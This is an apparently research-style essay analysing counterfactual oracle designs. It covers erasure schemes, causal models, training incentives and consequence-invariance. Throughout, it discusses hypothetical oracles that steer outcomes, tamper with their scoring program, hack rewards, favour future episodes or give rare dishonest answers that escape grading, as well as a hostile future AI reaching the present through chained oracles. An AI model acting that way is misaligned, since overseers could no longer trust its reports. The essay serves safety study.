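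Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a scheme meant to produce better answers than a human could alone. After an erasure, a human answers the question with the oracle's help on subquestions. Wei Dai worried that the oracle might shape its answers to the subquestions to make the main answer easier to predict. Paul Christiano replied that this shouldn't happen if each answer earns a reward only for its own question. Hubinger considered rewarding the oracle only when all the subquestions are erased as well, but with one question, ten subquestions and independent draws, that happens once in 10²² attempts. Wei Dai also noted that the human would then have to work through the whole tree of subquestions without the oracle's help, which the scheme was meant to provide.

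Predicting what people will write has a more alarming problem. A forum user called cousin_it, whose own entry was the message to one's past self, pointed out that the oracle predicts whatever the message would contain, including text by a hostile AI that has taken over in the meantime. The users would then read that text a week before the AI existed. If people in the unread world are also reading messages from the week after, they can pass those back too, and text from a hostile AI that arises decades ahead could reach the present through a chain of oracles. Armstrong awarded cousin_it $150 for finding this "bucket chain" flaw.

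The discussion produced a partial fix, in which everyone stops using oracles for N days whenever an erasure hits an oracle that predicts N days ahead. The message at the end of that period then can't contain anything from beyond it, and the chain has only one link. An AI that arises within the N days could still write the message. Wei Dai observed that it would have to be willing to accept some loss in its own world to gain control of a different one, where the erasure didn't happen. Such a system may or may not reason that way.

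### Asking again, and asking another oracle

For Armstrong and O'Rourke, the ban on repeat questions also covers asking a second oracle the same question. A stricter rule is to stop using all oracles after an erasure. Let E₁ and E₂ be the events that the first and second oracles' answers are erased. The users want E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected outcome when nobody reads either answer. But the first oracle's reward depends only on E₁, so it reports E(F | E₁). If users respond to an erasure by asking the second oracle, the first oracle's forecast is for a world in which they have read the second oracle's answer.

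Asking again after reading an answer, as the investor did to get 7.8, does no such harm. The first oracle's episode is already over, and asking again doesn't affect its erased episodes.

The rule has to cover more than identical questions. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that operators will be tempted to rephrase a question or split it up, and that answers to different questions can be logically connected. Suppose an erasure hides the profit forecast and the users ask instead how much tax the company will pay. If the tax rate is 25% and the oracle answers 1.5, anyone can work out that the forecast profit is 6, so the hidden forecast still reaches investors.

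Two organisations can cause the same trouble without breaking any rule of their own. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* imagines OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. The earlier company example, in which two oracles with separate draws drive each other's forecasts up to 10.5, ignores the rare episodes in which both answers disappear. Suppose each oracle has its own independent 1% erasures and both give the same answer o. When the system hides the first oracle's answer, there is a 99% chance that investors read the second's, and the company earns 4.2 + 0.6o. There is a 1% chance that they read neither, and it earns 6. The first oracle's best answer is therefore

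o = 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6o),

which gives o = 4.218/0.406, or about 10.4. The second oracle is in the same position and gives the same answer. Each one correctly reports what happens when its own answer goes unread, and neither reports the 6.

The result depends on how often the two erasures coincide.

| When one forecast is hidden, chance that investors read the other | What each oracle answers |
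|---|---|
| 0% (one shared draw) | 6 |
| 10% | 6.19 |
| 50% | 7.29 |
| 90% | 9.52 |
| 99% (independent 1% draws) | 10.39 |
| 100% | 10.5 |

These figures come from applying Armstrong and O'Rourke's reaction rule to a second oracle, which their experiment did not include. If a single draw decides both erasures, the answer returns to 6. An imperfectly shared draw also works fairly well, but the two erasures must coincide about 95% of the time to keep both answers within 0.1 of 6.

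An investor might prefer the pair of oracles. If both announce 10.39 and investors react as they would to a single forecast of that size, the company earns 10.43, so the prediction is almost perfect. It is accurate because the two oracles have together found the self-consistent answer, but some questions have more than one. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run are all self-consistent. If each oracle keeps adjusting to the other's latest forecast, the pair will settle near 10% if they start well below 60%, and near 90% if they start well above it. Neither oracle gains anything by steering the bank towards a run, since it earns a reward only when nobody reads its own answer, but the bank can still end up with a 90% chance of one because of where the forecasts started.

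Designers can also split a question between low-bandwidth oracles. Suppose they trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 possible answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that two harmless halves can be dangerous when combined, and that if the combined message got the oracles released, both could collect a much higher reward. They require that users be able to check and reward the first half before running the second oracle, which rules out splitting a question if the halves make sense only together.

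*Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that these problems can't be avoided just by having a counterfactual oracle predict a world in which it doesn't exist, because people in that world would still want an answer and would build another oracle to get it. The hypothetical would have to be a world where nobody can build oracles. Such a world might still produce useful alignment research, but it would be a poor guide to policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI. It also can't supply training data, because hiding an answer at random doesn't create a world without oracles.

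## The unread answer in a causal model

An oracle's answer goes unread if a random draw hides it, if the power fails before anyone can look, or if nobody ever built the oracle. A company's profit might differ in each case. Writing the design as a causal model lets designers state which case the oracle is describing and check whether the oracle could gain anything by influencing that case.

### Three steps from what happened to what would have happened

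*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines a structural causal model with two kinds of variables. The model doesn't explain the background variables, or noise, but includes a probability distribution over them. It explains each remaining variable with an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. Here is the company example in that form, with some uncertainty added to the baseline.

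- The baseline profit B is 4 or 8 with equal probability, so it averages 6.
- The erasure event E happens with probability 1%.
- The oracle gives an answer o, which depends on what it knows about the company.
- Investors see X, which is blank (∅) if E happens and equals o if it doesn't.
- The profit F is B if X is blank, and 0.7B + 0.6X otherwise.
- The reward is R = I_E × S(F, o), as before.

The baseline and the random draw behind E are the noise. Pearl represents an intervention by replacing a variable's equation with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged. Setting X to blank, written do(X = ∅), removes the rule that shows the forecast to investors. The average profit is then 6 whatever the oracle answers. Any other forecasters continue to publish.

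Pearl also has a procedure for cases whose outcome is already known. Suppose the oracle announces 6, investors read it, and the company earns 9.2. The procedure is used to work out what the company would have earned if nobody had read the forecast.

1. Infer the noise. Since 9.2 = 0.7B + 0.6 × 6, the baseline must have been 8.
2. Change the equation. Replace the rule for X with X = ∅.
3. Recompute. With a baseline of 8 and a blank X, the profit is 8.

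These steps are usually called abduction, action and prediction. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, show what goes wrong without abduction. In one example, a recorded drive shows a red car coming out of a side street, and the question is what the camera would have filmed if the driver had accelerated. A model given only the footage from before the red car appeared can produce a plausible video with no red car in it. They replayed the same simulated drives with different driving to find out what would have happened, and two learned driving models given only the earlier footage failed to match the results.

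A counterfactual oracle doesn't face this difficulty because it answers before anyone knows the profit. It has no outcome from which to infer the noise, so it answers 6 rather than 8. In Pearl's classification, it predicts the effect of an intervention. Despite its name, it doesn't need to answer counterfactual questions in Pearl's sense, which are about what would have happened in a case that has already occurred.

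That makes its task much easier. Random erasures can show what happens on average when nobody reads a forecast, but not what would have happened in a particular case. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013) gives an example about two friends. Bob goes to 90% of the parties that Ann attends and stays away from 90% of those she misses. Tonight both are absent. The chance that Bob would have come if Ann had depends on why he sometimes misses her parties. If he misses them because he is ill or busy, the chance is 90%. If he misses them only when he is angry with her, in which case he does the opposite of whatever she does, the chance is 100%, because his absence tonight shows that he isn't angry.

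The company example has the same ambiguity. After a published forecast of 6, the profit is 6.4 or 9.2, and without a forecast it is 4 or 8. Suppose some hidden factor made the years that would have been good without a forecast turn out badly with one. A profit of 9.2 would then imply that the profit would have been 4 without a forecast. The records of read and erased episodes would look the same as before, and the oracle's best answer would still be 6.

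### Which path the erasure cuts

A causal influence diagram shows the arrows of a causal model without the equations. It marks which variable an agent chooses and which one the agent tries to maximise. An arrow from A to B generally means that changing A could change B.

For a system whose answers people read, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* traces a path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. The reward also depends directly on the answer. The system can therefore get more reward by answering correctly or by making its answer come true.

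In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) prove a test for such incentives. The test first deletes any arrows that carry information the agent has no use for. The agent can gain from controlling a variable only if the remaining arrows form a chain from that variable to the agent's reward. To act on the incentive, the agent also needs a chain of arrows from its decision to the variable. Everitt and colleagues apply the test to the counterfactual oracle, which is in one of two modes depending on how a biased coin lands.

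In read mode, people see the answer and the reward is always zero. No arrows lead to the reward, so the oracle can influence the world but gains nothing by doing so. In reward mode, nobody sees the answer. The profit still affects the reward, so the oracle would gain from influencing the profit, but no arrow leads there from the answer. The oracle still benefits from being accurate because the direct arrow from answer to reward remains. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) introduces a single concept that covers both requirements, the instrumental control incentive, which concerns whether an agent can influence its reward through a given variable.

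*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* shows the two worlds side by side in a twin diagram. The answer can influence only the actual world, but the reward depends on the profit in the hypothetical world.

The two worlds have separate copies of everything that the equations determine, but they share the noise. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* illustrates this with a dice game. A player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. In the hypothetical version, the red die has a six on every side. Because the green die shows the same number in both worlds, the hypothetical score beats the actual one whenever the actual red die shows less than six, which has probability 5/6. If the player threw the green die again in the hypothetical world, the probability would be 0.74. In the company's twin diagram, the shared noise is the baseline. If the baseline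 is 8 and the oracle answers 6, the actual profit is 9.2, the hypothetical profit is 8, and the reward compares the answer of 6 with the hypothetical profit of 8.

*Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025) proves that twin diagrams give the same results as Pearl's three steps for models whose equations always have exactly one solution. The company model meets this condition because the profit comes after the oracle's answer. If the answer had to equal the outcome that follows it, the model would contain a loop, since each would depend on the other. For Oesterheld and colleagues' bank, that loop has three solutions, so the proof doesn't cover it. Hiding the answer breaks the loop in the hypothetical world, because the outcome there no longer depends on the answer.

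Only one of the two worlds in a twin diagram ever happens, so the original design needs real erasures. The designers could instead try to reward every episode by inferring, from the profit after the answer was read, what the profit would have been if it had gone unread, as in the step from 9.2 to 8. No user would lose an answer, but a mistake about how investors react would let the answer affect the oracle's reward, which erasure prevents.

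Suppose the designers believe that a forecast adds 50% of its value to the profit, when it actually adds 60%. They would infer a baseline of (F − 0.5o)/0.7, which equals B + o/7. The answer now affects the number that the program compares it with, and the best answer under squared error moves from 6 to 7. Such mistakes would be hard to avoid with a learned model. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that such calculations require a model with high causal accuracy.

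If no chain of arrows leads from a variable to the reward, there is no incentive to control that variable, whatever numbers appear in the equations. This guarantee is strong, but it holds only if the diagram is correct. Every missing arrow is a claim that changing one thing could not change another, and even a very rare leak of erased forecasts would make one of those claims false. The result also depends on which variables the modeller draws separately. The diagram of reward mode looks safe if the scoring program is treated as part of the reward. But if the program is drawn as its own variable, it lies on a path from the answer to the reward that the erasure leaves intact, and an answer that tampers with the program could exploit that path.

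The diagram also gives little indication of which world the answer describes. If two oracles have independent draws, the path through the profit is cut for each, so neither gains by steering the company. Each still answers about 10.4 instead of 6, because investors usually read the other oracle's forecast.

### Conditioning on an erasure and causing one

Armstrong and O'Rourke give the oracle's best answer as E(F | E), the average profit in episodes where an erasure happens. If we treat leaving the answer unread as an intervention, the relevant quantity is E(F | do(E)), the average profit if somebody made the erasure happen. The two can differ, but they are equal when a purely random draw decides E.

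To see why, let U stand for all the noise in the model apart from the draw. This includes the baseline and anything that influenced what the oracle knew. Once U is fixed, the equations determine the profit in an erased episode, so write that profit as h(U). Then:

- E(F | E) = E(h(U) | E), because the profit in an erased episode is h(U);
- E(h(U) | E) = E(h(U)), because the draw is independent of U;
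- E(h(U)) = E(F | do(E)), because an intervention hides the answer and leaves U alone.

Pearl gives a more general condition. Observing E and setting E have the same effect on the probability of F if, after deleting every arrow that leads out of E, E and F are independent according to the remaining diagram. A purely random draw meets this condition because no arrows lead into it, so nothing connects it to the profit once the arrows leading out are deleted.

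Now suppose a power cut can also hide the answer. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the unread profit be exactly 6 in a normal year. There is a 1% chance that the random draw hides the forecast and, independently, a 1% chance of an outage that hides it and also cuts the profit to 2. (None of the papers discusses this case, and the figures are a calculation for illustration.)

The answer is hidden in a fraction 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199 of episodes. An outage occurs in 0.01/0.0199 of those, or about 50.3%. So

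E(F | E) ≈ 0.497 × 6 + 0.503 × 2 ≈ 3.99.

Hiding the answer deliberately doesn't cause an outage, so after an intervention the chance of one is still 1%:

E(F | do(E)) = 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × 2 = 5.96.

The oracle earns its reward in the erased episodes, so it answers 3.99. Anyone who reads that forecast can tell that there was no outage and the company would have earned 6 if nobody had read it. After investors read 3.99, the company earns about 6.59.

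The oracle's incentives are sound here, because its answer affects neither the chance of an erasure nor the profit in an erased episode, so it has no reason to manipulate anyone. But it has learned the correct answer to a different question from the one intended.

Making the random erasures rarer makes the problem worse, because outages then account for a larger share of the episodes that earn a reward. With the chance of an outage fixed at 1%, the oracle's answer depends on the draw as follows.

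| Chance of a random erasure | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.36 |
| 1% | 3.99 |
| 10% | 5.63 |
| 50% | 5.92 |

Armstrong's preference for a small ε, which lets users keep more answers, therefore has a drawback if anything else can hide an answer. This is easy to fix for outages if the system records why each answer disappeared and gives a reward only when the random draw selected the answer to be hidden. Outages are then no more common in rewarded episodes than in others, and the best answer is 5.96.

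This is harder when people are the other cause. Operators might hold back forecasts during a crisis without recording the reason, which would tie erasures to bad years in the same way. If they held back alarming forecasts, the answer would also affect its own chance of being erased, and the argument for the oracle's safety would no longer hold.

### Erasing the answer only in a planning model

Holtman's oracle simulates a blank screen instead of erasing real answers. It separates the learning world, where real people read the screen, from the planning world, a model the system uses to choose what to display. The oracle produces an answer in five steps.

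1. The system keeps a record of past states of the world, the texts it displayed, and the states that followed.
2. A learning algorithm turns this record into a prediction function L, which gives the probability of each possible next state from the current state and the displayed text.
3. When a user asks a question, the system starts from the current state and runs L forward with a blank screen in place of an answer. In Holtman's version, every question is about the world two time steps ahead.
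4. A quality function scores each candidate answer by how well it describes the simulated outcome.
5. The system displays the candidate with the highest expected score.

If L correctly predicts what investors do when they see a blank screen, the simulated profit averages 6 and the oracle displays 6. The 7.8 that the company really earns doesn't affect the oracle's score. Holtman deliberately makes the planning world inaccurate, since nobody will really see a blank screen, but L still needs to predict correctly what would happen if they did.

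The most obvious saving is that users never have to do the work that an erasure would require. The system also doesn't have to wait for an outcome before it can score a candidate, so a disaster that would destroy a real scoring program can still appear in a forecast. (L has to learn about such disasters from records that none of them has ended, which may be difficult.)

The planning world also addresses the concern that an oracle might treat its own answer as evidence about other oracles like it. No arrow leads from the candidate answer to the simulated world, so the simulated profit is the same for every candidate, as long as the system actually chooses its answers by this calculation.

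Holtman notes that other oracles are still a problem, because people in the planning world may consult a second one when they see a blank screen. Elsewhere, Holtman suggests editing the objects in a planning world, for example by surrounding the machine with a barrier that doesn't exist in reality. The same technique could remove every other oracle from the simulation, which random erasures can't do. But the simulation would then be further from anything in the record, and its forecasts would be harder to trust.

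The blank screen already causes this kind of trouble because the record contains no blank screens. A learning algorithm that represented a blank as a forecast of zero would fit the recorded profits perfectly and predict an unread profit of 4.2. Holtman calls a learning system reasonable if L approximates the real world well enough, and suggests a minimum benchmark score as one possible standard. A benchmark made from the same record would never include a blank screen, so it couldn't reveal the error. Holtman's substitute data, from answers to unrelated questions, would help if investors respond to the absence of news about this company in the same way whatever else is on the screen.

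Hiding answers only by accident can be worse than never hiding them. Suppose the system never erases an answer on purpose, but the 1% outages still hide some. Every blank screen in the record comes with a profit of 2. If the system can't detect outages, it may learn that blank screens go with profits of 2 and forecast 2. If it can detect them, it has no examples of a blank screen without an outage.

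So when outages can hide the answer, three ways of making "nobody reads the answer" precise give different results.

| Method | What it averages over | Unread forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on E | real episodes in which the answer was hidden | 3.99 |
| Setting E | all episodes, as they would go if somebody hid the answer | 5.96 |
| Editing a planning model | simulated episodes with a blank screen | 5.96 if L has the causes right, 2 if it learned about blanks only from outages |

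The first two rows are for an assumed random erasure rate of 1%, and the 2 in the last row is for a rate of zero. Editing the model counts as an intervention only if L has captured what a blank screen causes, rather than what usually accompanies one.

A few real erasures would be a good test of that. In the version without outages, the unread profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8. The average of 16 randomly erased episodes then has a standard error of 0.5, so a model that predicts 4.2 when the true average is 6 would be off by 3.6 standard errors. At an erasure rate of 1%, collecting 16 erased episodes takes about 1,600 questions. After that, the designers could make erasures much rarer, but probably not stop them altogether, since investors may change how they react.

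## Training a predictor without rewarding its effects

The argument for the erasure scheme assumes an oracle that gives whichever answer has the highest expected reward. Developers can't write such an oracle directly, so they train a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. The trained model may not behave as if it were maximising the reward they had in mind. Its behaviour depends heavily on what information the adjustments are based on, especially whether that includes the effects of earlier answers.

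### From a reward to an update rule

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai translates the scheme into machine learning terms. An erasure means the system has selected the current episode for training. The outcome then serves as the label, the correct answer in supervised learning. The system does not train on episodes in which people read the predictor's answer. It keeps selecting training episodes, so the predictor can adjust when the world changes, though Dai warns that it might perform very badly while adjusting.

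For the company, the simplest possible predictor stores one number, o. After each erased episode, it moves o a fraction η of the way towards the profit F:

o ← o + η(F − o).

This is gradient descent on squared error, which changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With η = 0.1, a forecast that starts at 0 reaches an average of 5.97 after 50 erased episodes, which takes about 5,000 questions if 1% of episodes are erased.

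If the developers apply the same rule to read episodes, the profit is 4.2 + 0.6o and the average step is η × 0.4 × (10.5 − o), so the forecast settles at 10.5. The update contains no term for the forecast's influence on profit, but the forecast still becomes self-consistent because the profits used as labels change with it.

In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, adjusting a forecast towards each outcome gives a different result from maximising its score. Suppose the published probability of a run starts at 50% and moves a little towards 1 after each run and towards 0 after each quiet period. It will drift down to 10%, while a forecast that starts at 70% will drift up to 90%. A developer who instead tried many forecasts and kept the one with the smallest average error would choose 100%. Both methods use squared error on episodes where the forecast is read, but only the second favours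 a forecast for making the outcome easier to predict.

A predictor can avoid steering even when people read its training answers, if its developers use the right kind of update. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists three ways steering could still appear. The model might search over possible predictions and choose by expected score, because it was built to or learned to. It might learn only from historical data and then recognise, in use, that it can influence the outcome. Or its developers might use a training method that isn't based on gradients.

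### Drawing after the answer

Paul Christiano proposed a similar scheme for predicting people's judgements. *Human in the counterfactual loop* describes an automated system, such as an asset trader, that makes too many decisions for anyone to check. Whenever it needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with probability, say, 0.001%. On heads, it consults a human, who can reply long after the decision. Either way, it predicts what the human would say if the coin came up heads, and it acts on that prediction. At a million decisions a day, the human would review about ten.

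Christiano gives two reasons not to reduce that probability to zero. A human who steps in once a century may have forgotten what the job is, and a weak predictor needs real examples of the human's judgement. A stronger predictor could work with very few examples, because it could learn a lot about what people object to from other evidence.

In this version the system flips the coin first, so the scheme works only if the predictor can't tell how it landed. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano makes the random selection after the predictor answers. That order is safer because the predictor can't learn the result of a selection that hasn't happened yet.

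In most supervised learning, developers collect and label a fixed archive of examples, train the system on it, and then deploy the system. Christiano points out that the examples become less relevant over time and may contain coincidental patterns that don't hold in use, such as a company's name happening to go with high profits. If the system instead selects questions for grading at random after it has answered them, the graded questions are a fair sample of what people are asking. A predictor that does well on them must also do well, on average, on the rest. For a counterfactual oracle, doing well means accurately forecasting what happens when nobody reads its answer. Christiano considers this method excessive for most purposes and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographic random number generator for it, but he wanted to check that a robust version exists for extreme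 cases.

The guarantee covers only averages, which is a limitation when a single answer can do great harm. Suppose a predictor gives a disastrous answer to one question in 1,000. Over 100,000 questions, it will give about 100 such answers. At an erasure rate of 1%, about 99 of them will reach readers and about one will be graded. There is a 37% chance that none will be graded.

When a predictor is trained on an archive of outcomes from before it existed, its answers can't have affected those outcomes, and no user has to give up an answer. But its answers will have effects once people use it, and good performance in training doesn't determine what it will do then. The erasure scheme avoids this change of setting because the predictor can't tell in advance whether its answer will be erased.

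### What the trained system pursues

Armstrong replied to worries about scheming across episodes that designers define the reward, so they can make it episodic. Dai lists the remaining gap as an inner alignment problem, meaning that a trained system may not pursue the goal that its training rewarded. Here the intended goal is to minimise the error in the current episode, conditional on that episode being selected for training.

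In the discussion of Dai's post, the researcher Alex Turner objected that a physical program computes the error, and no such program is entirely beyond the predictor's influence. Another commenter replied that gradient descent won't optimise for tampering with the program. Dai then explained why this isn't enough. A model that tries to make its answer close to the label behaves the same as one that tries to make the program output a low number in every training episode without tampering, so those episodes give training no basis for preferring the first. Even the first model might reduce its error by changing the label, if it found a way out of its box. The designers need a system that minimises its error while acting as if it had no influence on the label, which Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent". Dai also withdrew the post's claim that the scheme makes reward hacking impossible.

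Later in the discussion, a commenter called Ofer described a simple training algorithm that would produce a system that sacrifices accuracy now to do better in later episodes. The algorithm replaces the model's parameters with random ones after every failed episode and leaves them alone after every success. Suppose half of all random models succeed 90% of the time, and the other half make their future episodes easier and so succeed 99% of the time. The first kind lasts 10 episodes on average and the second kind lasts 100, so the second kind will be in place about 91% of the time. The algorithm therefore favours models that make their own future episodes easy, even though it uses only the result of the current episode.

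Dai doubted that gradient descent would do the same, because an update computed from one episode should move the parameters away from anything that makes that episode worse. Ofer agreed, but thought the argument still applied to evolutionary algorithms. Evan Hubinger called the problem "non-myopia" and considered it plausible even under ordinary training, because an agent that cares about the future in general might be simpler, or easier for training to find, than one that stops caring at an artificial boundary between episodes. Dai answered that a model would probably have parameters controlling how far ahead it looks, and that gradient descent would keep turning them down. Hubinger replied that standard reinforcement learning discounts the future only within an episode, so a system trained that way might naturally apply the same discounting beyond the episode's end.

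Dai's position seems stronger to me for a counterfactual oracle that answers in a single step. The episode has no later step that the oracle could learn to influence, and under a proper scoring rule any dishonest answer lowers its expected score. But training can correct only behaviour that appears in graded episodes. A system that sacrificed accuracy on one question in 100,000, when the stakes were unusually high, would very likely never be corrected.

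Even a perfectly episodic goal might not be harmless. Ofer suggested that an oracle that cares only about its current error might try to bring about many copies of itself that are certain to score well, to raise the chance that it is one of them. Another commenter noted that training would penalise this behaviour if it happened in a training episode, and Ofer accepted that the concern was an inner alignment problem.

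### Experiments with hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested some of this on very small models in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in its own future data. The system has an incentive to cause such a change if it would improve the system's performance, and the incentive is hidden if the system wouldn't learn to act on it. The researchers designed two environments in which a learner can do better in the next step by doing worse in the current one.

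In the first, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next step. Doing this adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the next step's error, so it lowers the total error whenever that variance is above 0.25. Models trained by ordinary gradient descent didn't learn to do this.

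The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training without changing the measure of performance. This method runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often learned to give the worse prediction now to make a later task easier.

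The second environment is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting | Reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating in the current step, but an agent that always defects averages −1/2 and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues trained agents to maximize only the current reward, which should make them defect. Agents trained with REINFORCE, a standard method, did defect, but agents trained with population-based training often cooperated, even when selection took place after every step.

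That last result is surprising, because selecting after every step rules out comparing agents' performance over longer periods. It happens because an agent's current move is correlated with its previous one. Suppose all five agents in a population cooperate, and then one switches to defecting. It earns 1/2, and the procedure copies it over another agent. In the next step the copy earns 1/2, because the agent it replaced had cooperated, while the original defector earns −1/2. The procedure then overwrites the original defector with the copy, so defection doesn't spread.

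The same correlation can mislead a learner even without a population. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. If the previous move were random, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But an agent that usually repeats its last move mostly compares defecting after defecting, which earns −1/2, with cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, so cooperating looks better. In 10 of 30 runs, agents trained to ignore the future ended up cooperating most of the time. These runs began with conditions that favoured cooperation: an invented memory of a bad defection and a cooperative first state. Without those conditions, the agents always learned to defect.

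Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that each one's sacrifice benefits the next. It reduced the unwanted behaviour in both tests to nearly its level under ordinary training, and it worked in all 30 Q-learning runs. But with only 10 learners and selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

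A third experiment simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones and changed how likely they were to return. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%. Context swapping didn't help in this experiment.

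These experiments show that a developer can bring out an incentive by changing only the outer part of the training process. They don't show how likely a large modern model is to behave this way, because the networks were tiny and Krueger and colleagues deliberately built environments in which the data could shift. Similar feedback now occurs when language models train on data they helped to produce. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) notes that updating such a model can change its future training data, but it is about statistical estimation and doesn't test for incentives.

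An oracle's developers could make the same mistake without using an unusual algorithm. Suppose they train several oracles only on erased episodes, and chance variation leaves them with forecasts between 5.5 and 6.5 for the company. The developers then keep whichever oracle has been most accurate in use, so they are selecting on published forecasts rather than erased episodes. A published forecast of 5.5 has a squared error of 4, and a published forecast of 6.5 has a squared error of 2.56, so they keep the oracle with the highest forecast. If they repeat this over many generations, with fresh variation each time, selection will keep pushing the forecast towards 10.5.

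### Consequence-invariance

Bengio and colleagues require consequence-invariance, the property that training never favours a predictor because of what its released predictions bring about. The training objective, the update rule and the choice between saved versions of the model must contain no signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor for those consequences, whether they actually happened or someone merely predicts or desires them. Fornasiere and colleagues call the resulting training signal "myopic" because it depends only on how accurately the predictor answers the given question with the data at hand.

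The predictor trains on a fixed dataset to match the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities obtained by updating a prior on that dataset. Users may ask it about the future, including the effects of its own answers. Training can penalise an answer for differing from the posterior, but not for leading to an outcome that somebody dislikes.

Developers may add outcomes observed after release to a larger dataset for a later training run, as ordinary records. The wording of those records would affect what the next version learns. Suppose the first version publishes a forecast of 6 and the company then earns 7.8. If the next dataset records only the earnings, the second version may forecast 7.8, which starts the familiar climb to 10.5. If the dataset also records that a forecast of 6 was published beforehand, it instead gives the second version a point on the reaction function. Bengio and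 colleagues have the predictor treat its released answers as interventions, which fits the second kind of record.

#### Shuffling the future

A rule against certain signals is hard to state precisely, so Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition. It uses a shuffle, written σ, which is a one-to-one rearrangement of all possible worlds. A permitted shuffle changes neither the past nor the prior probability of any event. For example, it could swap heads and tails in a fair coin toss that hasn't happened yet.

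Write Q(y | x) for the predictor's probability of y given x. The predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every permitted shuffle,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

If relabelling the future leaves the prior unchanged, it must also leave the predictor's answer unchanged. For the coin, swapping heads and tails is such a relabelling, so the predictor has to give them the same probability. A training process is consequence-invariant if relabelling the future before an update has the same effect as relabelling it afterwards. An objective that gave extra credit to predictors whose answers led to heads would fail this condition, because after the swap the extra credit would go to different predictors.

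The Bayesian posterior has this property, and the proof is short. Let D be the dataset and P₀ the prior.

1. The posterior probability of σy given σx is P₀(σy and σx and D) divided by P₀(σx and D).
2. D belongs to the past, so the shuffle leaves it unchanged, and D can be replaced by σD in both places.
3. The top is now the prior probability of a shuffled version of "y and x and D", and the bottom that of a shuffled version of "x and D".
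4. Permitted shuffles don't change prior probabilities, so the ratio equals P₀(y and x and D) divided by P₀(x and D), which is the posterior probability of y given x.

Invariance doesn't imply accuracy, since a predictor that answers 50% to every question is also invariant. A half-trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors, so designers can't expect it to be invariant. Bengio and colleagues therefore require invariance of the training process, not of every predictor along the way. They concede that this property is hard to check from a system's outputs, and they leave open exactly how it relates to the ban on signals. But they argue that rewarding a predictor for bringing about one of two equally probable futures would violate both.

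#### The random walk

The main example is a counter that goes up or down by 1 at each step. Before each step, the system publishes a probability that the counter will go up. If the published probability is between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the true probability. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system publishes. The system could steer the counter toward 5 by publishing 3/4 whenever the counter is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above, and each forecast would be perfectly calibrated.

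Now apply a shuffle that swaps up and down throughout the future. The counter's position z becomes −z, and a published probability q becomes 1 − q. An invariant predictor must then satisfy

Q(up | z) = 1 − Q(up | −z).

An invariant predictor has to announce 1/2 at position 0. If it announces 3/4 at position 3, it has to announce 1/4 at position −3. It therefore can't steer to 5, because that would require announcing 3/4 at both 3 and −3.

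Bengio and colleagues note that steering towards zero passes the test, because zero is its own mirror image. They add that the protection generally depends on how many such symmetries exist and can be expressed in the questions the predictor answers, but they don't analyse this. The example also relies on a prior that treats all published forecasts as equally likely.

The mirror test also permits a more worrying predictor, which could announce 3/4 at every position above zero and 1/4 at every position below it. The counter would then move away from zero by an average of half a unit per step, and after 1,000 steps it would typically be about 500 away. The predictor does not control the direction, but if being far from zero on either side is harmful, this symmetry gives no protection.

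### A bound on dangerous predictors

A real predictor will stop short of the accurate posterior at the end point of training, so Bengio and colleagues want to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor at any stage. In their design, a guardrail withholds any answer that the predictor estimates would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with this guardrail, releasing its answers would raise the odds of that harm by more than a set factor compared with never answering. This could happen only if the predictor underestimated the harm.

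Their theorem groups predictors by how well they score on the training objective. It says that at every step of training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when the parameters are still random. C is the largest factor by which training raises that share within a group. For illustration, if at most one in a billion random predictors in each group is dangerous, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The proof only averages over the groups, so the strength of the bound depends on how small C and R are.

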